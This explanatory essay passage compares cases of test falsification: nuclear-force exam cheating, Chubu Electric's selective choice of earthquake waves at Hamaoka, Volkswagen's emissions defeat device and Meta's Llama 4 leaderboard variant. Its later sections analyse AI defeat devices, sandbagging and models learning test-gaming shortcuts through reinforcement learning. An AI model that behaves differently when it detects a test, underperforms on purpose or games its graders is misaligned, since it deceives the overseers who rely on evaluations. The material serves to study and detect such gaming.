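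They had grounds for this, because the Air Force had also promised sweeping reform after the errors of 2007 and 2008, and the independent review found that its attention to many of the problems soon faded. Fujii-Takamoto argues that the official investigation put too much blame on the missile force's leaders, when the Air Force as a whole had neglected the force for decades. On that view, changing the exams would address only the most recent result of the neglect. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, doubted that any of the changes would be enough, because crews knew their mission was no longer a priority.

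### The Navy's exams at Charleston

In early 2014 the Navy was dealing with its own cheating scandal at Charleston, South Carolina, where it trains sailors to run the reactors in its ships and submarines. The exam was part of an advanced qualification that sailors in the nuclear force needed to become chief petty officers. Many had sought the Charleston posting to earn that qualification, and some had bought homes there. They routinely worked 12-hour days and studied afterwards.

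The independent review found the two cases very similar. In both, an exam originally meant to check whether people could do a task had come to determine their careers. Holmes looked at leadership and culture as well as individual misconduct, whereas the Navy's investigators concentrated on the accused sailors and did not examine whether the organisation had contributed. The reviewers asked the Navy to report on those wider causes and noted that cheating had also occurred elsewhere in the fleet.

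Sailors in other parts of the Navy's nuclear force told the reviewers that examiners adjusted exams to produce the expected number of failures, because outsiders would conclude that an exam was too easy if too many people passed. Examiners added obscure questions and asked sailors to recite procedures that nobody should carry out from memory on a real reactor. Sailors who studied harder therefore faced harder exams that had less to do with their work, and the reviewers found that many had become cynical about the process. The reviewers found similar problems in the Air Force's nuclear units, where tests also grew harder when the results looked too good.

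## Chubu Electric's selected earthquake data at Hamaoka

On 5 January 2026 Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, announced that it might have understated the strongest earthquake shaking its Hamaoka nuclear plant could face. It had told the regulator that it chose among simulated earthquakes by a fixed rule, but its staff had often chosen the ones they wanted. The simulations themselves were apparently genuine, whereas Kobe Steel's staff typed in strengths that no machine had measured and some of Malmstrom's officers handed in other people's answers.

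Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along an undersea fault zone called the Nankai Trough. The company shut the plant down in 2011, at the government's request, after the Fukushima accident. It applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015.

### The shaking a reactor must withstand

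A design-basis ground motion is the strongest shaking engineers assume a plant must survive. They use it to check whether the buildings, pipes and pumps are strong enough. They usually give its peak acceleration in gal, where 981 gal is about the acceleration of gravity.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced the agency that had handled TEPCO's hidden cracks, must approve this figure before a reactor can restart. According to slides Chubu Electric presented in October 2024, the NRA first reviews earthquakes, tsunamis and geology, then the plant's equipment, then the detailed design and operating rules. Until a company has settled the ground motion, it cannot know how much strengthening the plant needs.

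A higher ground-motion figure can be very expensive. Suppose a pipe support uses 70% of its permitted stress in an 800-gal earthquake. If stress rises in proportion to the shaking, the support will use 105% at 1,200 gal, and the owner will have to reinforce it. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) points out that a lower figure could reduce the cost and duration of this work.

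Peak acceleration is only a summary, because the same earthquake can shake a stiff pipe violently and a tall building gently. Engineers therefore also use a response spectrum, which shows how strongly the shaking would move simple structures that sway at different speeds. They test designs against "waves", which are records of how the ground moves over time. According to Chubu Electric's January 2024 slides, the ground motion for the area around Units 1 to 4 consisted of 25 waves.

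| Source of the waves | Number | Highest peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| A formula based on past earthquakes | 1 | 1,200 gal |
| Simulated ruptures of particular faults | 23 | 1,173 gal |
| Earthquakes not tied to a known fault | 1 | 1,034 gal |

The figures for Unit 5 were much higher, up to 2,094 gal. An earthquake in Suruga Bay in August 2009 had shaken that unit nearly three times as strongly as the others, and investigators later found soft ground beneath it that amplified the waves.

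The falsification concerned the simulated ruptures. The plant's headline figure of 1,200 gal came from the formula, not from the waves staff selected. But an honest selection might have included simulated waves above 1,200 gal, which would have raised the figure.

### Twenty simulations and an average

Chubu Electric simulated each large earthquake on a computer by adding together many small ones along a fault. It used random numbers for details that nobody can predict, such as exactly where in each patch of the fault the shaking starts, so the same fault produces a different wave when the random numbers change.

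The company needed one representative wave for each of 225 cases, which differed in such things as the fault, its angle and the point where the rupture began. In January 2019 it told the NRA that for each case it ran 20 simulations with different random numbers, calculated their average response spectrum and took the wave closest to that average. Under this rule, staff have no say in which wave is used.

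Chubu Electric's 31 March 2026 report to the government describes two ways staff got round the rule. In one, used from 2012 at the latest, they made many, perhaps 100, sets of 20 waves, found the wave nearest the average in each, and chose the set whose representative wave they preferred. The contractor's reports left out the rejected sets, so the company could not reconstruct how staff had made these choices.

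From 2018, staff also chose a wave first and then picked 19 others that made it the closest to the average. To find the first wave, they put perhaps 2,000 simulated waves into a spreadsheet and kept those that fitted under the design spectrum the company had already derived from the formula. A contractor's report noted that waves had been swapped for two of the faults.

The company sorted the cases by what its contractor's reports could confirm.

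| What the contractor's reports showed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff chose among many sets of 20 | 105 |
| Staff chose a wave and built the set around it | 3 |
| Staff reused the random numbers from a related case | 40 |
| Unclear | 77 |

In interviews, employees told the company that they had built sets around a chosen wave in 80 cases, not three. The company would otherwise have missed almost all of these.

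### How far selection can lower the result

A hypothetical fault shows how much each method can achieve. Its simulated waves have normally distributed peak accelerations, with a mean of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 200 gal. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example considers only each wave's peak.

An honest engineer runs 20 simulations. The average of 20 varies much less than a single wave, with a standard deviation of

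200 ÷ √20 ≈ 45 gal

so the representative wave will usually be within about 100 gal of 1,000.

A second engineer makes 100 sets of 20 and keeps the one with the lowest average. The lowest of 100 such averages is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean:

1,000 − 2.5 × 45 ≈ 890 gal

A third engineer wants 700 gal. An honest set would have an average that low only about once in 100 billion attempts, but the engineer has 2,000 waves to choose from, and about 130 of them are below 700. The engineer takes the 700-gal wave and adds

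- nine waves at roughly 610, 620 and so on up to 690
- nine waves at roughly 710, 720 and so on up to 790
- one more at 725

These 20 waves average about 701 gal, so the 700-gal wave is the closest to the average. A regulator who repeats the calculation will get the same answer.

| Method | Representative wave | Share of simulated waves that are stronger |
|---|---|---|
| One set of 20 | About 1,000 gal | 50% |
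| Lowest of 100 sets | About 890 gal | 71% |
| Set built around a chosen wave | 700 gal | 93% |

Nobody has changed a simulated value in any of these cases. But the waves in the third set vary much less than they should, and a reviewer who knew the normal spread could notice that. The engineer could hide it by mixing in some very weak and very strong waves.

Searching more sets helps the second engineer only a little. NEI Magazine reports that the selection at Hamaoka sometimes involved nearly 30,000 data points. If all of these were waves, they would make 1,500 sets, and the lowest average in the invented example would fall only to about 850 gal.

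The reductions at Hamaoka may have been smaller than in the example. Real waves shake the ground in three directions and affect many kinds of structure, so a wave that is weak in one respect may be strong in another. By March 2026, Chubu Electric had not established what an honest selection would have produced.

### The fault beside the plant

Staff started building sets around chosen waves in response to a demand from the regulator. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu Electric to include an earthquake on the nearby A-17 fault, which had left no trace at the surface. It also asked the company to assume that earthquakes on nearby faults could start less than 8 kilometres deep. In August the company agreed to 5 kilometres. Both changes could increase the calculated shaking at the plant.

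Staff first looked through many sets of 20 waves for a suitable representative wave. When they found none, they chose a single wave and assembled a set to match it. They later used this second method for earthquakes in which a rupture between two tectonic plates also sets off a nearby fault. They skipped the search in those cases because they expected the results to be very severe.

For these combined earthquakes, staff kept waves that did not greatly exceed the design spectrum. In the company's example, the limit was 1.1 times the spectrum. Before settling on a wave, staff checked it with the engineers responsible for making the plant's buildings and equipment withstand earthquakes. The ground motion is supposed to determine how strong the plant must be, but this check may have let the plant's existing design influence the choice of ground motion.

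In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, Kamisawa (2026) guesses that staff wanted to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal. The company's account of the spreadsheet supports this guess, since staff used the design spectrum as their filter. There is less direct evidence of what they looked for when choosing among complete sets, because nobody kept the rejected ones.

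As at Kobe Steel, an outsider raised the standard, and staff who could not easily meet it changed how they produced the evidence. This removed some of the caution the NRA had asked for at Hamaoka. The NRA could see that the company had moved the top of the earthquake zone to 5 kilometres, but it could not see that staff had then picked a convenient wave from the new results.

### Pressure and dismissed warnings

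A committee of outside lawyers delivered its report to Chubu Electric on 11 September 2026, and the company published it three days later. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), the committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that the committee could not judge the other 17 because documents were missing.

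The committee concluded that the manipulation began in 2012 at the latest, as the company had said in March. It blamed pressure over the delayed restart. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team seeking the permit. The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation. Wakasugi, a software engineer who blogged about the report, had the impression that unreasonable schedules and the need to cover up earlier falsehoods had kept the practice going.

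In August 2018 someone in the nuclear civil engineering department, which prepared the ground motion, pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not explain how staff selected the waves. Five months later the company described a method to the NRA, but staff were using a different one. Others in the department repeatedly asked for the documents to describe what staff had really done, but the company never corrected the documents. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), senior management dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021.

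The company also had formal checks, but they were weak. Staff gave the contractor instructions in meetings and emails rather than in a detailed written order. A few people in one department approved the waves without recording their reasons, and the department's quality assurance staff did not challenge this. In June 2018 the company added experienced specialists from outside the ground motion team to check the documents. However, no rule required the person approving a document to check whether the specialists' comments had been addressed.

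Chubu Electric had strict procedures for designing reactor equipment. It did not apply them to the ground motion, on which the design depended, because it regarded the ground motion as an assumption behind the design rather than part of it.

### Why years of expert review missed it

The NRA discussed Hamaoka's ground motion at many meetings between July 2015 and September 2023, when it accepted the result as broadly reasonable. Its experts asked hard questions about which faults could move and how deep the earthquakes might be, and they made Chubu Electric change its answers.

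But their questions were about assumptions visible in the documents. The company made its selection afterwards, and the documents showed a set of 20 waves, one of which really was closest to the average. The documents were also consistent with one another, as the records of TEPCO's rigged tests had been. The only sign of anything wrong was in the records of other simulations, which the company did not submit.

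Minutes from Shizuoka prefecture show that its expert panel considered the ground motion in January 2024, after the NRA had accepted it. Chubu Electric explained to the panel how it had dealt with the NRA. If the panel started from the same documents as the NRA, its review added little protection.

Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how the company produced them. The criticism is fair, because the contractor's reports contained enough to expose the practice, and the company could not give a reasonable explanation once the NRA asked to see them. The NRA could also have stopped staff from trying new random numbers until they liked the result, either by choosing the numbers itself or by requiring the company to fix them before running anything.

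### From the tip-off to the admission

The NRA learned of the practice from an outside tip in February 2025. On 15 May its staff asked Chubu Electric to look into how it had set the ground motion, and they held a first meeting six days later. The department then told the president that it could explain everything on technical grounds, without mentioning any suspicion of wrongdoing.

At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, NRA staff asked for the contracts and the contractor's reports, and wanted to check the originals. In late November the department admitted to the company's compliance division that the reports showed staff choosing among many sets of 20. On 1 December it also admitted that staff had selected waves that were not the closest to the average. The president learned of this the next day, and the company informed the NRA on 18 December.

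Before that, the NRA had spent more than five months getting explanations from the department under suspicion. Japan's earlier regulator had done much the same with TEPCO, and in both cases a contractor's records were decisive.

Staff may also have used the time to hide what they had done. *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026), a Jiji story carried by Adnkronos, reports that the NRA secretariat found the data fraud continued after the hearings began in May 2025 and affected 69 of the 225 sets of data. The NRA had accepted the ground motion in 2023, so the finding presumably refers to data that staff prepared to support their explanations. NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said he felt there had been "malicious intent".

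### Withdrawal and discipline

The NRA stopped its review in December 2025. On 14 January 2026 it ordered Chubu Electric to report on the affair, and on 26 January it began an inspection. Yamanaka raised the possibility of formally rejecting the restart, but the NRA was waiting for the committee's report before making a final decision.

On 14 September the company announced that it would withdraw both applications, so the NRA would have no applications to reject. President Kingo Hayashi and Chairman Satoru Katsuno resigned at the end of the month. Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself. Staff had manipulated the data under pressure to restart the reactors sooner, but after more than twelve years the company will have to begin the review again.

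Minoru Yasui, the new president, gave the industry minister an improvement plan on 26 November. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company also disciplined seven former executives. Chubu Electric asked Katsuno, president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay. The former head of nuclear civil engineering will return half of two years' salary. Hayashi received no punishment because investigators had not confirmed any direct involvement.

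Chubu Electric has also searched for similar cases. By March its staff had compared about 44,000 pages for the Unit 4 review with the underlying evidence, and had read about 78,000 pages of that evidence for signs of improper instructions. They had found nothing but had not yet checked the ground motion itself. The company acknowledged that this search could not detect every kind of falsification and said it might also question employees.

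In September NEI Magazine reported another scandal at Hamaoka, in which workers had put official approval seals on documents without permission. The company said this did not affect safety because the units involved no longer held used fuel. The industry ministry ordered the company to find out whether other departments had done anything similar.

It is unknown whether other utilities have selected their waves in the same way. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric's Data Fraud Undermines Japan's Nuclear Energy Policy* (2026) reports that Yamanaka said in January that the NRA did not plan to look for similar fraud at other plants. Fault simulations are a common way to set a ground motion, so staff elsewhere probably had the same opportunity to select waves.

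### Expert judgment and falsification

Engineers have to select earthquake scenarios because they cannot plan for every possible rupture of every fault. Detailed structural analysis takes a lot of work, so it is also reasonable to use one representative wave rather than 20.

Chubu Electric had a respectable reason for reusing random numbers in the 40 cases where it did so. It wanted to compare a basic earthquake with a variation, such as one in which the fault releases more stress. If the random numbers changed too, nobody could tell which change had altered the shaking. Yet the committee left only 17 cases undecided, so it must have found something improper in at least 23 of these 40. One possible reason is that if staff had picked a weak wave for the basic earthquake, the variation's wave would probably be weak as well, because it used the same random numbers.

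According to Wakasugi, the committee wrote that some people at the company had developed their own "theory of justification" and sense of justice. Phoenix Television reports that certain groups had come to accept these arguments. An engineer could make a fairly good argument that every wave in the spreadsheet is a possible result of the same earthquake, that the number 20 is arbitrary, and that the average is only a convention.

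Some critics of nuclear power agree that the average is a poor guide, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In a lawsuit against another nuclear plant, the city of Hakodate (2015) argued that Japan's methods were fundamentally flawed because they relied on the average of past earthquakes. It pointed out that shaking at nuclear plants had exceeded the design-basis ground motion six times in ten years. In the invented example, even the honest method leaves half the simulated waves stronger than the representative one. That is a reason to add a margin and does not excuse staff who choose a weaker wave.

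The more basic problem with the engineer's argument is that an arbitrary rule is useful only if people follow it. The NRA could accept an average of 20 because it thought staff had no control over which 20. Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* quotes Koshun Yamaoka, the NRA member in charge of earthquake reviews, as saying, "If this were research, it would be fabrication or falsification of data."

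A selection is suspect when people make it because of the results they have seen, and it becomes falsification when they describe it as something else. If Chubu Electric had told the NRA that it made 100 sets and chose one, the NRA could have asked why and looked at the other 99. It might have rejected the method as bad engineering, but it would not have been deceived. Employees had been asking for that disclosure since 2018. Staff could have written down their reasons for the choice if they had believed those reasons would satisfy another expert.

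## Volkswagen's test-detecting software and the Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Chubu Electric's staff had to select their earthquake waves case by case, but Volkswagen's engineers built their cheating into the cars, so nobody had to alter a result or be in the laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test.

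AI researchers often cite the Volkswagen case when they discuss AI evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, call it a representative example of technology that makes a test uninformative. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that an AI system might similarly "play along" while people monitor it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) says the US government thought it was rewarding low emissions but was only rewarding cars that passed a test.

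Other companies have also sold products that behaved differently during testing than in later use. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink during testing but rejected it after a later software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

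### How the software recognised a test

The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017). In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. When they found they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, they decided to cheat on the test. Prosecutors alleged that employees disagreed about the project at a meeting and that a senior manager let it go ahead.

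In the standard test, a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while the car stays in place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn. Every car follows the same schedule so that the results are comparable. Drivers on ordinary roads almost never speed up and slow down in exactly that pattern, so software can identify a test by comparing the car's speed over time with the schedule.

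When Volkswagen's software detected an emissions test, it ran the car in a "dyno mode" that met the limits. Otherwise it used a "street mode", which cut back the emissions controls so far that cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that dyno mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 Volkswagen changed the software so that cars started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when they detected a test. The new version also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers hardly needs to move. These changes made the cheating more precise, but when Volkswagen installed the update in existing cars, it told regulators and customers that the purpose was to deal with durability and emissions problems.

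### The road tests and the penalties

The official test could not reveal the cheating because the cars met the limits on the laboratory rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road too. In March 2014 the university reported that some Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The researchers only had to drive the cars in a way that did not match the official test's published schedule, so they did not need to know how the software worked.

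The EPA and its Californian counterpart then questioned Volkswagen for about 18 months. Employees used data and presentations to blame innocent technical faults. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would look for such software in its routine oversight of carmakers.

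The computer scientist Kirill Levchenko, of the University of California San Diego, led a team that found the code in copies of the cars' software, which it obtained from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) reports that the part that detected a test was labeled "acoustic condition", which gave no hint of its purpose.

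Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion had dealt with the cars on the road and the environmental harm, so the American total was about $20 billion. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees. Under the settlement, Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

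### Meta's two versions of Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two AI models that anyone could download, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. As evidence of Maverick's quality, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks AI models. Maverick ranked second on the site, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Visitors to LMArena type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that allows for the strength of each opponent. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, its chance of winning a vote between them is

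1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

when ties are ignored. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

The version of Maverick that scored 1417 was different from the one people could download. Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that other Meta material described this version as "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also did well on LMArena.

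LMArena replied two days after the release that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and promised to rank the downloadable version (full statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version was in 32nd place on 12 April, though the differences between models' scores were often small.

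Meta had not broken an explicit rule, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. But in early 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him from the interview as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was openly critical of Meta by then, but his statement is consistent with what the company had already disclosed about LMArena.

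The score was accurate for the model that earned it, but it misled people who assumed it described the model they could use. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless for that reason. Meta's conduct is a weaker example of falsification than Volkswagen's, because a careful reader of Meta's announcement could learn of the experimental version, whereas Volkswagen hid its software from regulators for years.

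### Private tests of many versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on LMArena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had tested ten between January and March. LMArena let companies enter unreleased models under codenames and did not require them to publish the scores.

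A company that tests many versions and releases the one with the best score can benefit from luck. In a hypothetical example, a company enters several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly what the margins of error in *The Leaderboard Illusion* imply.

| Copies tested | Average score of the best copy |
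|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1217 |
| 27 | 1222 |
| 50 | 1225 |

An extra 22 points would raise the model's apparent chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%. But many models have similar scores, so a small gain can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

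Companies could also train their models on the questions that LMArena's visitors asked. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. To measure the benefit, they trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from LMArena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

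Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on LMArena. They disclosed this and explained that their experience submitting models had prompted the study.

### LMArena's reply and the present rules

LMArena, now called Arena, disputed much of the study, especially the claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points. Arena pointed out that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the scores varied. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

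Arena is probably right that a 100-point gain is too large to come from luck alone. The invented example gives only 25 points for 50 copies, and a larger gain would require versions that differed in quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes its simulation inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and another about 50 points from 20, although testing more versions should increase the gain.

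Arena answered that the identical copies' scores, 1069 and 1052, had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but the researchers' complaint was that a company could keep the score that was higher by chance and discard the other.

Arena's dispute with the study over open models was mostly about categories. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the activity on the site, and objected that the study put the figure at 8.8%. The published study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights makes 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

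Arena also denied favouring large companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no academic laboratory testing models privately and suspected that only some developers knew this was allowed.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the practice of testing dozens of models and not publishing the low scores. The practice resembles Chubu Electric's selection of waves, because outsiders see only the chosen result. But visitors to Arena keep voting on the chosen model after its release, so any luck in its score should wear off, whereas nothing comparable corrected the choice of waves at Hamaoka.

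Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, and the later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

- The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, or that the developer has publicly promised to release within two weeks.
- A developer who wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if they differ.
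- The developer must keep the model available for at least 30 days.
- If a developer tested a model anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release.

These rules would have excluded Meta's experimental version unless Meta had released it. They don't stop companies from choosing among private results. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of versions, such as to three at a time. Arena still shares those scores only with the developer and sets no fixed limit. It argues on its website that companies would test many versions privately anyway, and that testing them on Arena gives the public some influence.

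### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device

The legal term for software like Volkswagen's is "defeat device". The EPA's definition covers any device that bypasses, defeats or disables a required part of a vehicle's emissions controls, and does not mention tests. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for something that detects a test and changes its behaviour to get a better result.

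In Ferrara's definition, *M* is an AI model, φ is the stated criterion for passing the test, where higher values are better, and π is a property of the input that is either present (π = 1) or absent (π = 0). The model contains a defeat device if some property π meets three conditions.

1. **Discriminator:** P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π). The property is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
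2. **Concealed swap:** M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0). The model behaves differently when the property is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
3. **Gap:** E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0. On average, the model does better on the stated criterion in tests than in use, by at least some amount Δ.

In Volkswagen's case, π is whether the car's speeds match the published schedule. Let φ be 1 when the car's emissions are within the limit and 0 when they are not. If the car always passes in the laboratory and always exceeds the limit on the road, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible.

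Ferrara also counts Llama 4 Maverick as a defeat device. It fits the definition only if *M* means everything Meta offered under the name Maverick and π is whether a question came from LMArena, because those questions went to the experimental version. It is doubtful that Meta concealed the swap, since its announcement mentioned the experimental version. LMArena did not think the disclosure was clear enough, but the definition does not specify how clear a declaration must be.

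### Which of the human cases fit

The same three conditions can be applied to people and equipment, if *M* includes the staff who run the test.

| Case | What was different during the test | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's cars | Software ran the full emissions controls | Yes |
| TEPCO's containment leak test | Staff added air to the vessel | Yes |
| Guard exercises at Y-12 | Managers gave warnings and used their best people | Yes |
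| Exams at Malmstrom | Some officers had the answers | Partly |
| Kobe Steel's certificates | Nothing about the metal | No |
| Chubu Electric's earthquake waves | Nothing about the simulations | No |
| Private testing on LMArena | Nothing about the chosen model | No |

At TEPCO, staff knew when the official test was taking place and secretly added air for it, so the plant was tested in a different condition from normal operation. Kobe Steel changed only the record, and its metal was exactly as strong in the laboratory as in the customer's factory.

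The Malmstrom exams fit this pattern only partly. Officers who received the answers scored higher than they would have without them, but they worked from checklists on duty, so their exam scores are hard to compare with their performance at work.

The definition therefore covers only one of the four ways to falsify, rigging the thing tested, and not omitting a finding, altering a number or selecting data. A method for finding defeat devices can miss those other three. A road test exposed Volkswagen because its cars behaved differently on the road, but it would have found nothing if the company had run honest tests and entered false results for cars that narrowly failed. Catching that would have required comparing the reported results with the original readings or with a new test.

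### Problems with the definition

Ferrara deliberately leaves out intent. An outsider can vary a model's inputs and measure its outputs without knowing what its developers meant to do, much as the researchers in West Virginia compared emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Ferrara proposes to search for defeat devices by changing one kind of cue at a time, such as the format of a question or signs of monitoring, while keeping the task the same. If changing one kind of cue greatly changed the model's behaviour, that would suggest the model is responding to that cue. Ferrara has not yet tested this method, and acknowledges that it would miss any cue outside the five kinds it covers.

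Because the definition leaves out intent, it also covers models that pick up such behaviour in training without any developer planning it. But falsification is a knowing act. Ferrara chose the name "defeat device" partly because it implies a violation, yet the definition can apply when nobody has done anything wrong. The requirement of concealment does not exclude these cases, because developers cannot declare a swap they do not know about.

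Accidental training on test questions shows the difficulty. Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, some of which may contain questions from published tests. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model happened to see 300 of them in training. It answers 95% of those correctly and 70% of the rest, so its score is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%

If users hardly ever ask questions from the test, the model will answer about 70% correctly in ordinary use. Here π is whether the question was in the training data, and the gap is 7.5 percentage points. Ferrara accepts this as a defeat device and labels it "engineered (incidental)", although the paper elsewhere uses "engineered" only for devices that someone introduced deliberately. The score is certainly too high, but the model has not detected a test. It would answer the same question equally well for an ordinary user, whereas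 a Volkswagen changed its behaviour only when its software detected a test.

The formal definition also covers cases that Ferrara wants to exclude. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili. The test is entirely in English, but half of the model's users write in Swahili, so its average in use is 75%. If π is "the question is in English", the model meets the first and third conditions, with a gap of 15 points. It also meets the second unless the developer has disclosed the difference. Ferrara excludes models that simply do worse on unfamiliar inputs, arguing that no property of the input controls the change. But language is such a property, so the formal definition must also require that the model respond to signs of a test.

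Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test, creates a different problem because it makes the gap negative. For example, a model might be able to answer 80% of questions on dangerous biology but answer only 30% correctly when tested. If φ is the test score, the gap is 30 − 80 = −50 points, and the third condition fails.

Ferrara avoids this by making "approved for deployment" the stated criterion. If the developer releases only models that score below 50%, the model passes on its test behaviour but would have failed on its real ability, so the gap becomes 1 − 0 = 1. This is reasonable when the release rule is written down before the test. Without such a rule, whether the same low score counts as a defeat device depends on which criterion the person applying the definition chooses.

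## AI models that game their own tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but an AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Evaluation gaming means getting a good or convenient result in an evaluation without having the property the testers want to measure. A company can do this, as Meta arguably did when it cited the score of a special version of Maverick. A model can also do it by itself, and Ferrara's definition of a defeat device covers that case too.

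### How training can teach a shortcut

Developers usually teach a language model some of its skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automatic tests, which record whether the program passed but not how the model got it to pass.

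Suppose a model can approach a programming task in two ways. Honest work passes the grader 60% of the time. A shortcut, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, passes 95% of the time but solves nothing. At first the model takes the shortcut in only 1% of its attempts. After each round, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them. If *p* is the share of shortcuts in one round, the share in the next is

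0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*))

so each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the grader | Attempts that really solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 9% | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| 15 | 91% | 91.8% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 94.7% | 0.6% |

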